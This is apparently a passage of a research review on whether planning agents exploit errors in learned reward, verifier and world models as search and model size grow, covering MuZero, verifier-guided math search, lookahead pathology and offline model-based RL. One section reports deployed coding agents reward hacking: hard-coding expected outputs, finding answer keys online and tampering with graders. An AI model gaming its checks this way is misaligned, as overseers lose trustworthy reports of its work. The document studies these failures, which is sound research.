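The traffic result probably differs from Gao and colleagues' because the errors are of a different kind. The traffic task has one large loophole, and exploiting it takes a strategy that a weak agent can't learn, so agents below the threshold give no warning of it. The language-model proxies seem to have had many small errors, which a policy encounters gradually as it drifts. Averaging over thousands of prompts would also smooth out jumps that happen on only a few of them.

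Pan's team wrote the proxy formulas by hand and kept them fixed, so the experiments scale only the planner. They are evidence that a more capable policy is more likely to exploit an imperfect reward, but they don't show what would have happened if the reward had improved too. A learned reward model could still have the same kind of loophole if none of its training data came from agents skilled enough to use it.

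### Search guided by learned verifiers

Language models that solve mathematics problems often use a more literal kind of planner, which writes several partial solutions, scores them with a learned verifier, and extends only the best. Some verifiers estimate whether each step is correct, and others estimate the chance of reaching the right final answer. Both are reward models for unfinished work, and their mistakes can lead the planner to discard a good solution before it is complete.

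In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared search guided by a verifier's step-by-step scores with sampling complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was right. On a set of school problems, the search beat independent sampling by over 20 points when each method produced one solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points at 32 solutions. Depending on the model and problem set, 77% to 89% of the failed searches went wrong because the verifier discarded every promising partial solution the search had found.

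The comparison somewhat favours independent sampling, since a user with 32 answers still has to work out which one is right. Search kept improving as it produced more solutions, but more slowly than sampling did. Yu and colleagues found a clearer sign of exploitation when they fixed the number of surviving solutions at eight and let the verifier choose them from a growing number of candidates. Performance stopped improving and in some cases fell. The verifiers also did worse on problems at difficulty levels missing from their training. On the hardest level, one kind of verifier's deficit at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 points to 32.8 when that level was left out of its training.

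Later work reached a similar conclusion about unfamiliar problems. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), 7-billion-parameter verifiers guided a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Outside the verifiers' own subject, standard search got worse as its budget grew. The decline began at about five parallel solutions with five candidates for each next step on olympiad problems, and at about three of each on science questions. Each test had only 100 problems, so the exact turning points are uncertain. Using a verifier much larger than the model it guides evidently does not prevent this decline outside the verifier's training data.

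*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) explains the failure mathematically. When the program keeps only the top candidate, the search fails if the verifier scores one hopeless partial solution above all the promising ones. The verifier's largest errors therefore matter more than its typical ones. Keeping w solutions makes failure less likely, because w hopeless solutions must then score above all the promising ones.

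A better generator helps for the same reason. If more of the candidates are promising, a hopeless one has to outscore more of them to be selected. Strengthening the generator can therefore reduce exploitation even with a fixed verifier, whereas drawing more candidates from a weak generator mainly adds hopeless ones. None of these experiments enlarged the verifier along with the search, so they support the claim that a fixed verifier has a limit but don't show how fast that limit moves as the verifier grows. Researchers have also tried combining several reward models or penalising uncertain scores, and both remedies are also used in planning with dynamics models.

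### Reward hacking in deployed agents

People often cite cheating by the most capable systems of 2026, agents that write code and use tools, as evidence about exploitation and scale. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score by exploiting a weakness in the task instead of doing the work. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five OpenAI and Anthropic models, not including GPT-6.2 Astra.

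Other recent models did much worse. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences between models from the same year suggest that training choices matter more than capability. Thaman (2026) reports similar evidence in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Across 13 frontier models on tasks with built-in shortcuts, reward hacking rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% and varied with the style of post-training.

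It is harder to say whether newer generations cheat less. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the results mixed. The coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench found the same, except among Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found the reverse. The evaluator METR reported that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, released later, cheated more often than any other public model on METR's standard software tasks. The December rates look much better than these, but the tasks differ, so the figures don't form a single trend. Thaman also found that models that behave well on ordinary tasks may cheat on harder versions, so a low rate on a fixed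 benchmark could partly reflect tasks that have become easy.

These agents mostly exploit tests and graders rather than learned models. They find an answer key online, hard-code the expected outputs or tamper with the program that checks their work. Making a neural network larger does not fix a flaw in a test script. Cheating rates may be falling because developers have closed loopholes and trained agents not to use them, and Rogero's sources agree that cheating declines when tests become harder to exploit. The falling rates are therefore little evidence of whether a larger reward model withstands a stronger planner.

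Rogero does describe one case that involved a learned reward model. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models trained against it began to mention these creatures more, and because OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, the habit spread to several versions of ChatGPT. The damage was trivial and easy to see, but an accidental preference for answers that merely sound well supported would have been much harder to notice.

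## Does deeper search in a learned game model make play worse?

Games are good for testing whether more search worsens play when the learned model stays fixed. Researchers can multiply a program's search budget by 100 and count its wins. They can also replace the learned model with the real rules to measure how much its errors weaken play. Much of this work uses MuZero, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019.

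### How MuZero chooses a move

AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, looks ahead with the exact rules of a game. MuZero instead looks ahead with three functions it learns (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

- The encoder turns observations, such as the last eight positions in a game of Go or the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
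- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy prior over the next actions and a value, which estimates the total future reward from there.

MuZero then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. Each simulation has three steps.

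1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest sum of Q, the action's average estimated value so far, and a bonus. As described earlier, the bonus is proportional to the action's prior probability and shrinks as visits to that action accumulate. The step ends at an action that no simulation has tried.
2. The dynamics function computes the reward and hidden state that follow this action, and the prediction function supplies a value and a prior for the new state.
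3. The program adds the new estimate to the average Q of every action on the path and raises their visit counts.

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then chooses a move based on visit counts. It averages each action's value over its simulations, which dilutes isolated errors. If an action has 99 visits and an average value of 0.50, one more simulation that wrongly returns 1.00 raises the average only to 0.505. But the error also makes the search visit that action more often, so its effect fades only if the positions that follow the action get accurate values.

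To train the networks, the program feeds the actions from a recorded stretch of play through the dynamics function for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the observed one, the prior with the search's visit counts, and the predicted value with the game's result. In Atari, the value target combines the next few rewards with the search's estimate of what follows. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes this as expert iteration. Search makes better choices than the network alone, the network learns to imitate them, and the next search starts from a better prior.

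MuZero doesn't have to predict the next board or screen, because its search uses only rewards, values and priors. Two models that agree on these for every sequence of actions therefore lead to the same search. Not predicting the rest saves capacity that a model of every pixel would use for irrelevant detail. But training gives the model no targets for action sequences that the agent never took.

MuZero's handling of illegal moves shows how much its search depends on the prior. AlphaZero uses the game's rules to exclude illegal moves throughout the search tree, but MuZero excludes them only at the current position, where it can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the prior, because the network quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur in its training games.

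### Longer searches in Go and Atari

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested a fully trained MuZero in Go, extending its searches from the 800 simulations used in training, which took about 0.1 seconds, to as long as 10 seconds. Play kept improving, and MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searched with the exact rules. If the longer searches had been exploiting errors in the learned dynamics, MuZero should have fallen behind. Errors in judging positions could still have gone unnoticed, since AlphaZero's judgements are learned too.

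The selection rule may explain part of this. Suppose the prior gives an unusual move a probability of 1 in 10,000. If no simulation has tried the move, its exploration bonus is about 0.004 after 800 simulations and 0.08 after 80,000, on a scale where values run from 0 to 1. An untried move starts with Q = 0, so even the longer search would not try this one if a familiar move had a Q of 0.5. With 100 times the search budget, the planner still mostly examines more of the futures that are already plausible under the network's prior.

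Across 57 Atari games, average scores rose until about 100 simulations per move, twice the number used in training, and then dipped slightly. Choosing moves directly from the policy prior, without search, also worked well, so search had less to add. Schrittwieser and colleagues think the model was probably less accurate in Atari than in Go.

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju et al., 2024) found that planning could often correct the learned model's errors, but that very large search trees could still make play worse. The researchers trained MuZero on small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, and added a network that turned its hidden states back into images. In the board games, the imagined positions stayed accurate for a few moves but were blurry 20 moves ahead. In Atari, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts went wrong much sooner, especially beyond the five steps that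 training covers.

We would expect a plateau if the search had a fixed depth. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) gives an error bound, for a search rule like MuZero's, that separates the model's bias from the error from running too few simulations. Extra simulations reduce only the second error, so returns level off once the bias dominates. In practice a bigger tree is usually deeper too, and the bias grows with depth, which could explain the small decline in Atari.

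### What planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed parts of MuZero's planning to measure how much each contributed. They used eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pacman with generated mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9×9 Go and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They scored each agent on a scale where an untrained network gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

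| Where the agent uses deep tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one-step lookahead, for training targets only) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but not in the final test | 90.3% |
| Everywhere | 100% |

Search helped mostly during training, where it produced better learning targets and better data. In the final test, it substantially improved play only in Go and Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-link arm. Even in training, deep search was often unnecessary, and agents that searched only two steps deep performed reasonably well in Go and Sokoban.

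The team then gave the trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, instead of the usual 10 to 50, on every task except Go. At 625, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the usual budget. Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, the simplified Pacman got worse, and the other tasks showed no overall effect.

Next, they replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which removed every error in the dynamics. This raised the median score only about 2 points above the usual level, even with 625 simulations. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator gave the planner information that the agent could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. On most of these tasks, then, model errors had little effect on the score, and better planning could do little to improve it.

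When agents trained on a few Pacman mazes played in mazes of a different style, extra search with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. With the true simulator, performance began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. It still fell because the learned values and prior were also wrong in the new mazes. Improving the dynamics model alone may therefore just let the planner search further before it exploits those other errors.

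### What happens without the prior

Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines every action and ignores the prior. Any amount of it caused a catastrophic drop in performance, even with the true simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations the planner had tried each one and could pick the one with the highest estimated value. It did much worse than an agent that followed the prior. The value network had learned from positions that the agent's own play reaches, so its errors were probably larger elsewhere, and trying every action gave the planner a chance to choose an overrated one.

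This experiment suggests that the value network is part of the problem. To test the learned dynamics separately, He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. For the agents' own policies, the error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew steadily over 5 to 10 steps.

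The finding mentioned earlier, that the model is less accurate further from the agent's usual play, came partly from ranking every possible sequence of four or eight actions, depending on the task, by how likely the agent was to take it. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training. Models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If an early model underestimates a better policy, running more simulations won't lead the search to it.

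In the planning test, He et al. replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that the planner's estimates depended on the model's predictions. They ran the search with the learned prior and with a uniform prior, which treats all actions alike, using both the learned and the true dynamics.

Without the learned prior, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far less well than the same search in the true dynamics. With the prior, search in the learned model improved on the prior's choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander when given enough simulations, though by much less than search in the true dynamics did. In Breakout, search in the learned model never beat the prior.

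Even with perfect dynamics, a good prior makes search more efficient by directing simulations to promising moves. But in the two control tasks, removing the prior hurt performance more in the learned model than in the true one, and extra simulations did not quickly close the gap. He and colleagues checked one reason in Cart Pole and found that, without the learned prior, the search examined less familiar trajectories, for which the model's predictions were worse.

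### Whether the prior hides the errors

One way to read these results is that MuZero's model still overrates unusual sequences, but the prior keeps the planner from examining them. A developer who saw only MuZero's good results with longer searches might wrongly conclude that the model was accurate everywhere. The errors could matter again if the developer replaced the planner, moved the agent to an unfamiliar setting, or had it face an opponent who deliberately steered play into strange positions, as people have done to Go programs.

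The opposing view is that the prior is part of the system, so removing it tests an agent nobody would build. Expert iteration trains the prior and the model on the same games, which keeps the search near positions the model has learned about. An error the planner never acts on does not hurt its play. On this view, the fair test of scale is to strengthen the whole system and see whether it plays better.

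The second reading fits the Go results well, and it seems right as long as the agent stays in the game it trained on. But a stronger planner needs a sharper prior to stay equally close to familiar plans. With 100 times as many simulations, the unusual move in the Go example would need a prior probability about 22 times smaller. Training with bigger searches may sharpen the prior this much, but increasing only the final search does not.

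The prior can also keep the search from finding better plans, but weakening it would reduce the protection against model errors. Asking a planner for novelty may therefore be riskier than giving it more time to search.

### Deeper search with exact rules

Deeper search can make decisions worse even when the planner knows the rules perfectly, an effect called lookahead pathology. Beal in 1980 and Nau in 1982 found it in minimax search, which assumes that each side plays its best move. They studied artificial games in which each final position was a win or a loss independently of the others.

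Minimax takes the highest or lowest estimate at every level of the tree. The same kind of selection causes the optimizer's curse, so a deep search can amplify errors in the estimates at the bottom of the tree. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that this does not happen often in practice.

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, recount a 2010 explanation by Nau and colleagues of why real games mostly escape the problem. Pathology is worst when three conditions coincide:

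- players have many moves to choose from
- nearby positions differ greatly in value
- the program's evaluation of a position takes only a few distinct values

In most real games, a good position tends to lead to other good positions, so the errors do less damage. But Nau and colleagues found that deeper search made play worse in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that Monte Carlo tree search can also become pathological, meaning that it gets worse with more simulations. Their artificial games have a "critical rate", roughly the chance that any move other than the right one throws away a won position. They proved that search can be pathological at a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move throws away the win, even if it evaluates every position perfectly, provided that it explores very evenly.

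This happens because averaging blurs the difference between a good move and a bad one. Suppose each position offers two moves, and a winning player has only one that keeps the win. After the right move, the program is winning in all the positions one move later, compared with half of them after the wrong move. Three moves later, the figures are 75% and 62.5%, and five moves later they are about 69% and 66%. The gap halves with each move, so a search that spreads its simulations evenly over a deep tree compares two nearly identical averages.

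The proof requires far more exploration than is usual. For a search of 100 positions, the exploration constant has to be about 330, when values near 1 are typical. In experiments with 500 games for each combination of settings, however, play also declined at much lower values of the constant. The decline occurred with every setting that Nguyen and Ramanujan tried at a critical rate of 1, and almost disappeared at 0.5. They also used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of sampled positions, so high critical rates aren't purely artificial.

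MuZero's search uses a policy prior, and theirs did not. A sharp prior makes exploration uneven, so this sort of failure should be less likely in MuZero. Still, a drop in performance with more search does not prove that the planner is exploiting its model. Checking this requires a comparison with search using exact rules, which sometimes improves steadily with depth. In *PureTD* (2026), a backgammon program with learned judgements and exact rules had an error rate of 0.80 with no lookahead, 0.40 with one level and 0.29 with two, as measured by a separate analysis program.

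### Larger networks and longer searches together

The game experiments closest to joint scaling also use exact rules, so their networks supply only the values and the prior. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. All of them trained with searches of 64 positions. On the 9×9 board, Jones then tested saved versions with searches of 1 to 512 positions.

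Strength rose with the size of the search along an S-shaped curve and levelled off. Training could also replace search at a steady rate. A program trained with ten times as much computing could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the computing per move. The third view needs exchange rates like this, but this one shows how to reach a given strength with less computing. There was no sign of a point where more search made play worse.

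*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports a similar trade-off in AlphaZero agents that played Connect Four and Pentago with 300 search steps per move. A network with ten times as many parameters beat the smaller one about 88% of the time, until play was close to perfect. But the networks' average error on positions labelled by a game-solving program poorly predicted how strength would scale, similar to the findings on reward models in the previous section.

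In a further Connect Four test, Neumann and Gros gave every agent the same computing budget per move, so agents with larger networks had to search less. Strength rose with network size at first, but the largest networks broke the trend because the budget allowed them few search steps. With a bigger budget, the trend held up to larger network sizes. As the budget grows, enlarging both the network and the search will therefore probably give the strongest play.

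Larger networks can play worse than smaller ones, even with the same amount of search. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), the same researchers trained agents on Oware and Checkers, again with 300 search steps. Strength increased with network size up to a point and then fell. These games converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions are among the most common in the training data. The larger networks got better at judging those positions but worse at judging the early ones, which matter more. This change can go unnoticed because the average error may still fall.

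Search has also worked with learned rules at a much larger scale. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on game records and engine evaluations written as text. The model tracks the board, lists legal moves and estimates their value, so a tree search can run without a game engine. It reached Grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with about 10,000 simulations for AlphaZero.

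These chess tests all used the same network, so they don't show how much search a larger or smaller one could withstand. To guard against made-up positions, the search gives a branch a value of minus infinity if the model's output breaks the required format, and never returns to it. This doesn't catch wrong positions in the correct format, so the planner still depends on the model's accuracy for those.

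## Do larger dynamics models stop planners from exploiting them?

MuZero's search stays close to moves that the program has practised. An agent that learns entirely inside a dynamics model may lack this protection, and the clearest known case of model exploitation comes from such an agent. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model to simulate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

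One network learned to compress each frame from 10,000 recorded games of random play. Another, with 1.7 million parameters, learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. A controller with only 1,088 parameters then learned to play inside these predictions, without practicing in the real game.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the prediction network's internal state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

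To remedy this, they made the predictions more random by raising a temperature setting. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
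| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers with nearly perfect imagined scores. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, because the added randomness made survival harder in the model.

The lowest temperature, 0.1, is a less clear example of exploitation than it seems. In the longer version of the paper, Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the imagined monsters never fired at this setting, whatever the agent did. Almost any controller would have scored well, so the agent could learn little from training. Choosing a better temperature also requires access to the real game, because scores inside the model are highest at the lowest temperature and only real trials could show that 1.15 was best.

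The experiment kept the model and controller sizes fixed, so it isn't evidence about scale. It does show that a planner doesn't have to be strong to exploit a model, because a linear controller with about a thousand parameters did so.

### Training several models instead of one

A common remedy is to train an ensemble of networks that learn the same dynamics separately. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) used an ensemble to teach simulated robots to move. Their agent repeatedly collected data with its current policy, retrained the models on all the data so far, and improved the policy inside those models.

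When Kurutach and colleagues trained a policy for a swimming task with a single dynamics model, the predicted return rose during each round of training while the real return fell. They say expressive models such as deep networks make this problem much worse, because their predictions can be badly wrong where they have little data. If so, enlarging a network without adding data might increase exploitation, although the study did not compare networks of different sizes.

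The networks in the ensemble differed only in their starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. At every imagined step, a randomly chosen network predicted the next state, so the policy could not exploit one network's mistake over many steps. Policy training stopped once fewer than 70% of the networks predicted an improvement. Results improved as the ensemble grew from 1 network to 5, 10 and 20, especially on the harder tasks.

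How the planner uses the ensemble matters as much as having one. When Kurutach and colleagues used the mean or median of the networks' predictions as the agent's next state, the policy could still overfit, and on one task its performance fell late in training. A policy can exploit an average of several networks because the average is itself a single model.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Most of the running time went into training the networks, and the simulated humanoid task took about 100 hours on one graphics processor. Separate networks can train in parallel, but the total computation still grows with their number. Twenty copies of a model with billions of parameters would require a great deal of computation, so a developer who scales up one network may have to give up this protection.

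Ensembles also work only where their members disagree. Networks trained on the same data may all extend the same trend into a region the data doesn't cover, and the planner would then find an error they all share.

### Imagining only a few steps ahead

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) combined an ensemble with much shorter rollouts. The agent started from a state it had actually visited, simulated a few steps instead of a whole episode, and trained its policy on many such fragments. A separate learned value function estimated the rewards that would follow each fragment.

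Janner and colleagues began with a worst-case bound on how far the real return could fall below the predicted one. Taken literally, the bound implied that the model shouldn't be used at all. It assumed that the model's error rises steeply as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, so they measured the rise by training models on one policy's data and testing them on later policies. The error did rise with the KL divergence between the policies, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data.

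Janner and colleagues found that more data made the models more accurate on unfamiliar behaviour as well as on their own training data, which supports the optimistic view. However, they varied the amount of data, not the size of the network. The improvement they describe is also for nearby policies, so we may not learn much from it about the strange plans that a strong search can reach.

With the measured error in place of the assumption, the bound does recommend using the model. Let e be the model's one-step error under the current policy, and s the distance between that policy and the one that collected the data, both in total variation. Lengthening a rollout from k steps to k + 1 makes the agent less dependent on states from its outdated policy, which reduces the possible loss in proportion to γᵏ·s. The extra step also adds model error in proportion to e, with the same constant. The longer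 rollout therefore has the better guarantee only if

e < γᵏ · s

At γ = 0.99, the best rollout length is 69 steps if e is half of s, and 230 steps if e is a tenth of s. Each halving of the model's error adds 69 steps, so the recommended length grows only logarithmically with the model's accuracy. The safe horizon discussed earlier grows faster, although the two bounds measure different things.

The rollout lengths that worked in practice were much shorter. On a hopping task, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, even though Janner and colleagues judged the model accurate enough for them, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

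They also measured exploitation directly, which few later papers do. On the hopping task, the model's predicted returns for the trained policy closely followed the real ones. Across all their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation produces overestimates.

The drawback of short rollouts is that the model predicts only a little way ahead. Everything beyond the rollout depends on the value function, which is also learned and can have its own exploitable errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) tries to recover some of the lost lookahead by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts to that estimate.

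### Penalising uncertain predictions

If an agent has to learn from a fixed set of recordings, it can't discover its model's mistakes by acting on them. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, therefore subtract a penalty from every imagined reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

u(s, a) is an estimate of the model's error for action a in state s, and λ is the weight on that estimate. They prove that if u never understates the error and λ is large enough, a policy's real return is at least as high as its penalised return inside the model. The planner can then optimise the penalised return without overestimating the real return.

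The guarantee requires a large penalty. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so an error of one percentage point in the predicted probabilities cancels nearly all of the maximum reward for that step. A better model has a smaller u and therefore a smaller penalty, which in principle gives the planner more freedom.

In practice, nobody knows the true error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues instead use the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, with no guarantee, and they choose λ by hand. The penalty improved the score on 11 of 12 benchmark datasets of simulated robots. The exception was a hopping robot with a mixture of expert and mediocre recordings. On a scale where an expert gets 100, the agent scored 23.7 with the penalty and 56.0 without it. A policy that copied the recordings scored 111.9.

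The penalty still lets the agent go beyond the behaviour it has seen. Given recordings of a simulated cheetah that had learned to run, and a new reward for jumping, the penalised agent earned 4,017 and the unpenalised agent earned 2,971. The best recorded episode was worth 1,809 under the new reward.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. It trains four networks and labels a pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. An imagined plan that reaches an unknown pair ends there with a large negative reward.

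They also ran the same planner without this safeguard. At first it did about as well as earlier methods that use no model. After a few hundred steps of policy improvement, its real performance could quickly collapse on three of the four robots, a clear case of overoptimization against a frozen dynamics model. With the safeguard, the real return rose almost steadily, and the predicted return never went far above it. The hard cutoff scored 108.7 on the hopping dataset where the soft penalty had done badly, so the earlier failure was probably due to that particular penalty and not to caution in general.

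Kidambi and colleagues compared two datasets of equal size for each robot, one from random actions and one from a partly trained policy. Using the partly trained policy's data raised the final return from 2,354 to 3,642 on the hopping robot and from 1,001 to 3,663 on the four-legged one. They also prove that if the best policy spends some of its time in situations that the data doesn't cover, then in some environments every method that learns only from that data, whatever the size of its network, must lose return in proportion to that time. A larger network can help only where the missing situations resemble the recorded ones closely enough for it to generalise, which happens often in real environments but not in the ones that the proof constructs.

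### Data from the planner's own behaviour

The agents in both Kurutach's and Janner's experiments kept collecting data with their latest policy, which let them find errors that the planner had exploited. An accidental finding by Kurutach and colleagues suggests that those errors are valuable. Checking the policy's real performance was not the best way to decide when to stop each round of policy training, though it should have been the ideal test. The check made the agent too cautious, so it explored less and ended up with a worse dynamics model.

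Collecting such data means running the bad plans in reality, so some researchers try to produce it artificially. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (December 2025), Parthasarathy and colleagues synthesise extra training data to narrow the mismatch between how a world model is trained and how a planner uses it. With this data, gradient planning matched or beat a standard sampling planner in about a tenth of the time.

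### What happened when researchers enlarged the models

The best-known scaling results come from two families of agents, Dreamer and TD-MPC. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3, published in 2023, at six sizes from 12 million to 400 million parameters on two tasks. Larger models scored higher and needed less real experience. More training per step of real experience, which strengthens both the model and the policy that learns inside it, also helped. These experiments come closest to scaling a learned dynamics model and its planner together, and the researchers found no point at which increasing model size or training hurt performance.

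Hansen, Su and Wang's TD-MPC2, also from 2023, searches for actions at decision time. They trained a single agent on 80 simulated control tasks at each of five sizes, from 1 million to 317 million parameters. The average score rose with each increase in size, but only slightly with the last, from 48 million to 317 million.

Both sets of results fit the optimistic view, but they measure final performance, not exploitation. A larger model may score higher because it has fewer exploitable errors, or only because the agent's policy and value function, which grew with it, improved. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to record the prediction gap at each size or replace each model with the true simulator.

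Both agents also kept a strong safeguard as they grew, which was to use short rollouts. DreamerV3 imagines about 15 steps ahead and TD-MPC2 only 3, and each then relies on a value function. Neither experiment tested whether a larger model would work better than Janner's small one in a 200-step rollout. The experiments show that larger models work well with short rollouts, but not whether scaling makes short rollouts unnecessary.

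Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) is a stronger test in one respect. Its world model has about 2 billion parameters and learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft. The policy trained inside the model and then collected diamonds in the real game, a task that takes many thousands of actions, without having practised there. But training also penalised the policy for moving away from a second policy that imitated the recordings, so it stayed close to the kind of behaviour the model had learned from. The main results are again success rates, which don't show how much an unrestricted policy would have exploited the model's errors.

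Work on smaller systems also still uses the older remedies. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the MOPO penalty to stop policies that run on real robots from exploiting unreliable predictions. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined rollouts at the edge of the region the data covers, much as Kidambi and colleagues did. The textbook account in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents uncertainty penalties as the usual answer when an agent learns from fixed data. This is weak evidence that the remedies remain necessary, since researchers may keep a safeguard out of habit. But if models had become good enough to do without them, it would be odd that nobody had reported dropping them.

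### A larger search inside a frozen model

Many recent systems plan from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, a predictor estimates how each action changes the list, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of a goal image. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how well this distance works for choosing plans, using two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, unchanged.

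Both models come with a planner that uses the cross-entropy method. It works in rounds:

1. The planner draws random action sequences from a bell-curve distribution.
2. The model scores them, and the planner keeps the best few, known as the elites.
3. The planner fits a new bell curve to the elites and draws the next round from that.

After the last round, the agent executes the average of the elites, a plan the model has never scored. Each round builds on the previous one, so the method searches harder than the number of candidates suggests.

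Zhang and Li compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 samples) with the published setting (30 rounds of 300 samples), which scores 28 times as many sequences. They ran each setting on 144 episodes per task and executed every candidate from the final round in the simulator to see which ones worked. In PointMaze, the agent pushes a ball through a maze. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in Wall, it has to find the door between two rooms. The table shows the results for JEPA-WM in percent.

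| Task and search | Some final candidate works | Top-scored candidate works | Random final candidate works | Executed plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 |
| Push-T, large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 |
| Wall, large | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 |

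The larger search raised the real success rate on every task, including by 55 points on Push-T. DINO-WM showed the same pattern. This is good evidence against the idea that more search against a frozen model soon does harm, at least up to 9,000 sequences.

After the large search, however, the candidate with the best score was no more likely to succeed than one that Zhang and Li drew at random from the final round. On PointMaze, the top-scored candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time and the random one 76.9%. The model's scores had guided the search to a region where most plans work, but within that region they did not separate good plans from bad ones. I would not call this exploitation, because the top-scored plan was about as good as the others. Still, further search of the same kind would probably gain little.

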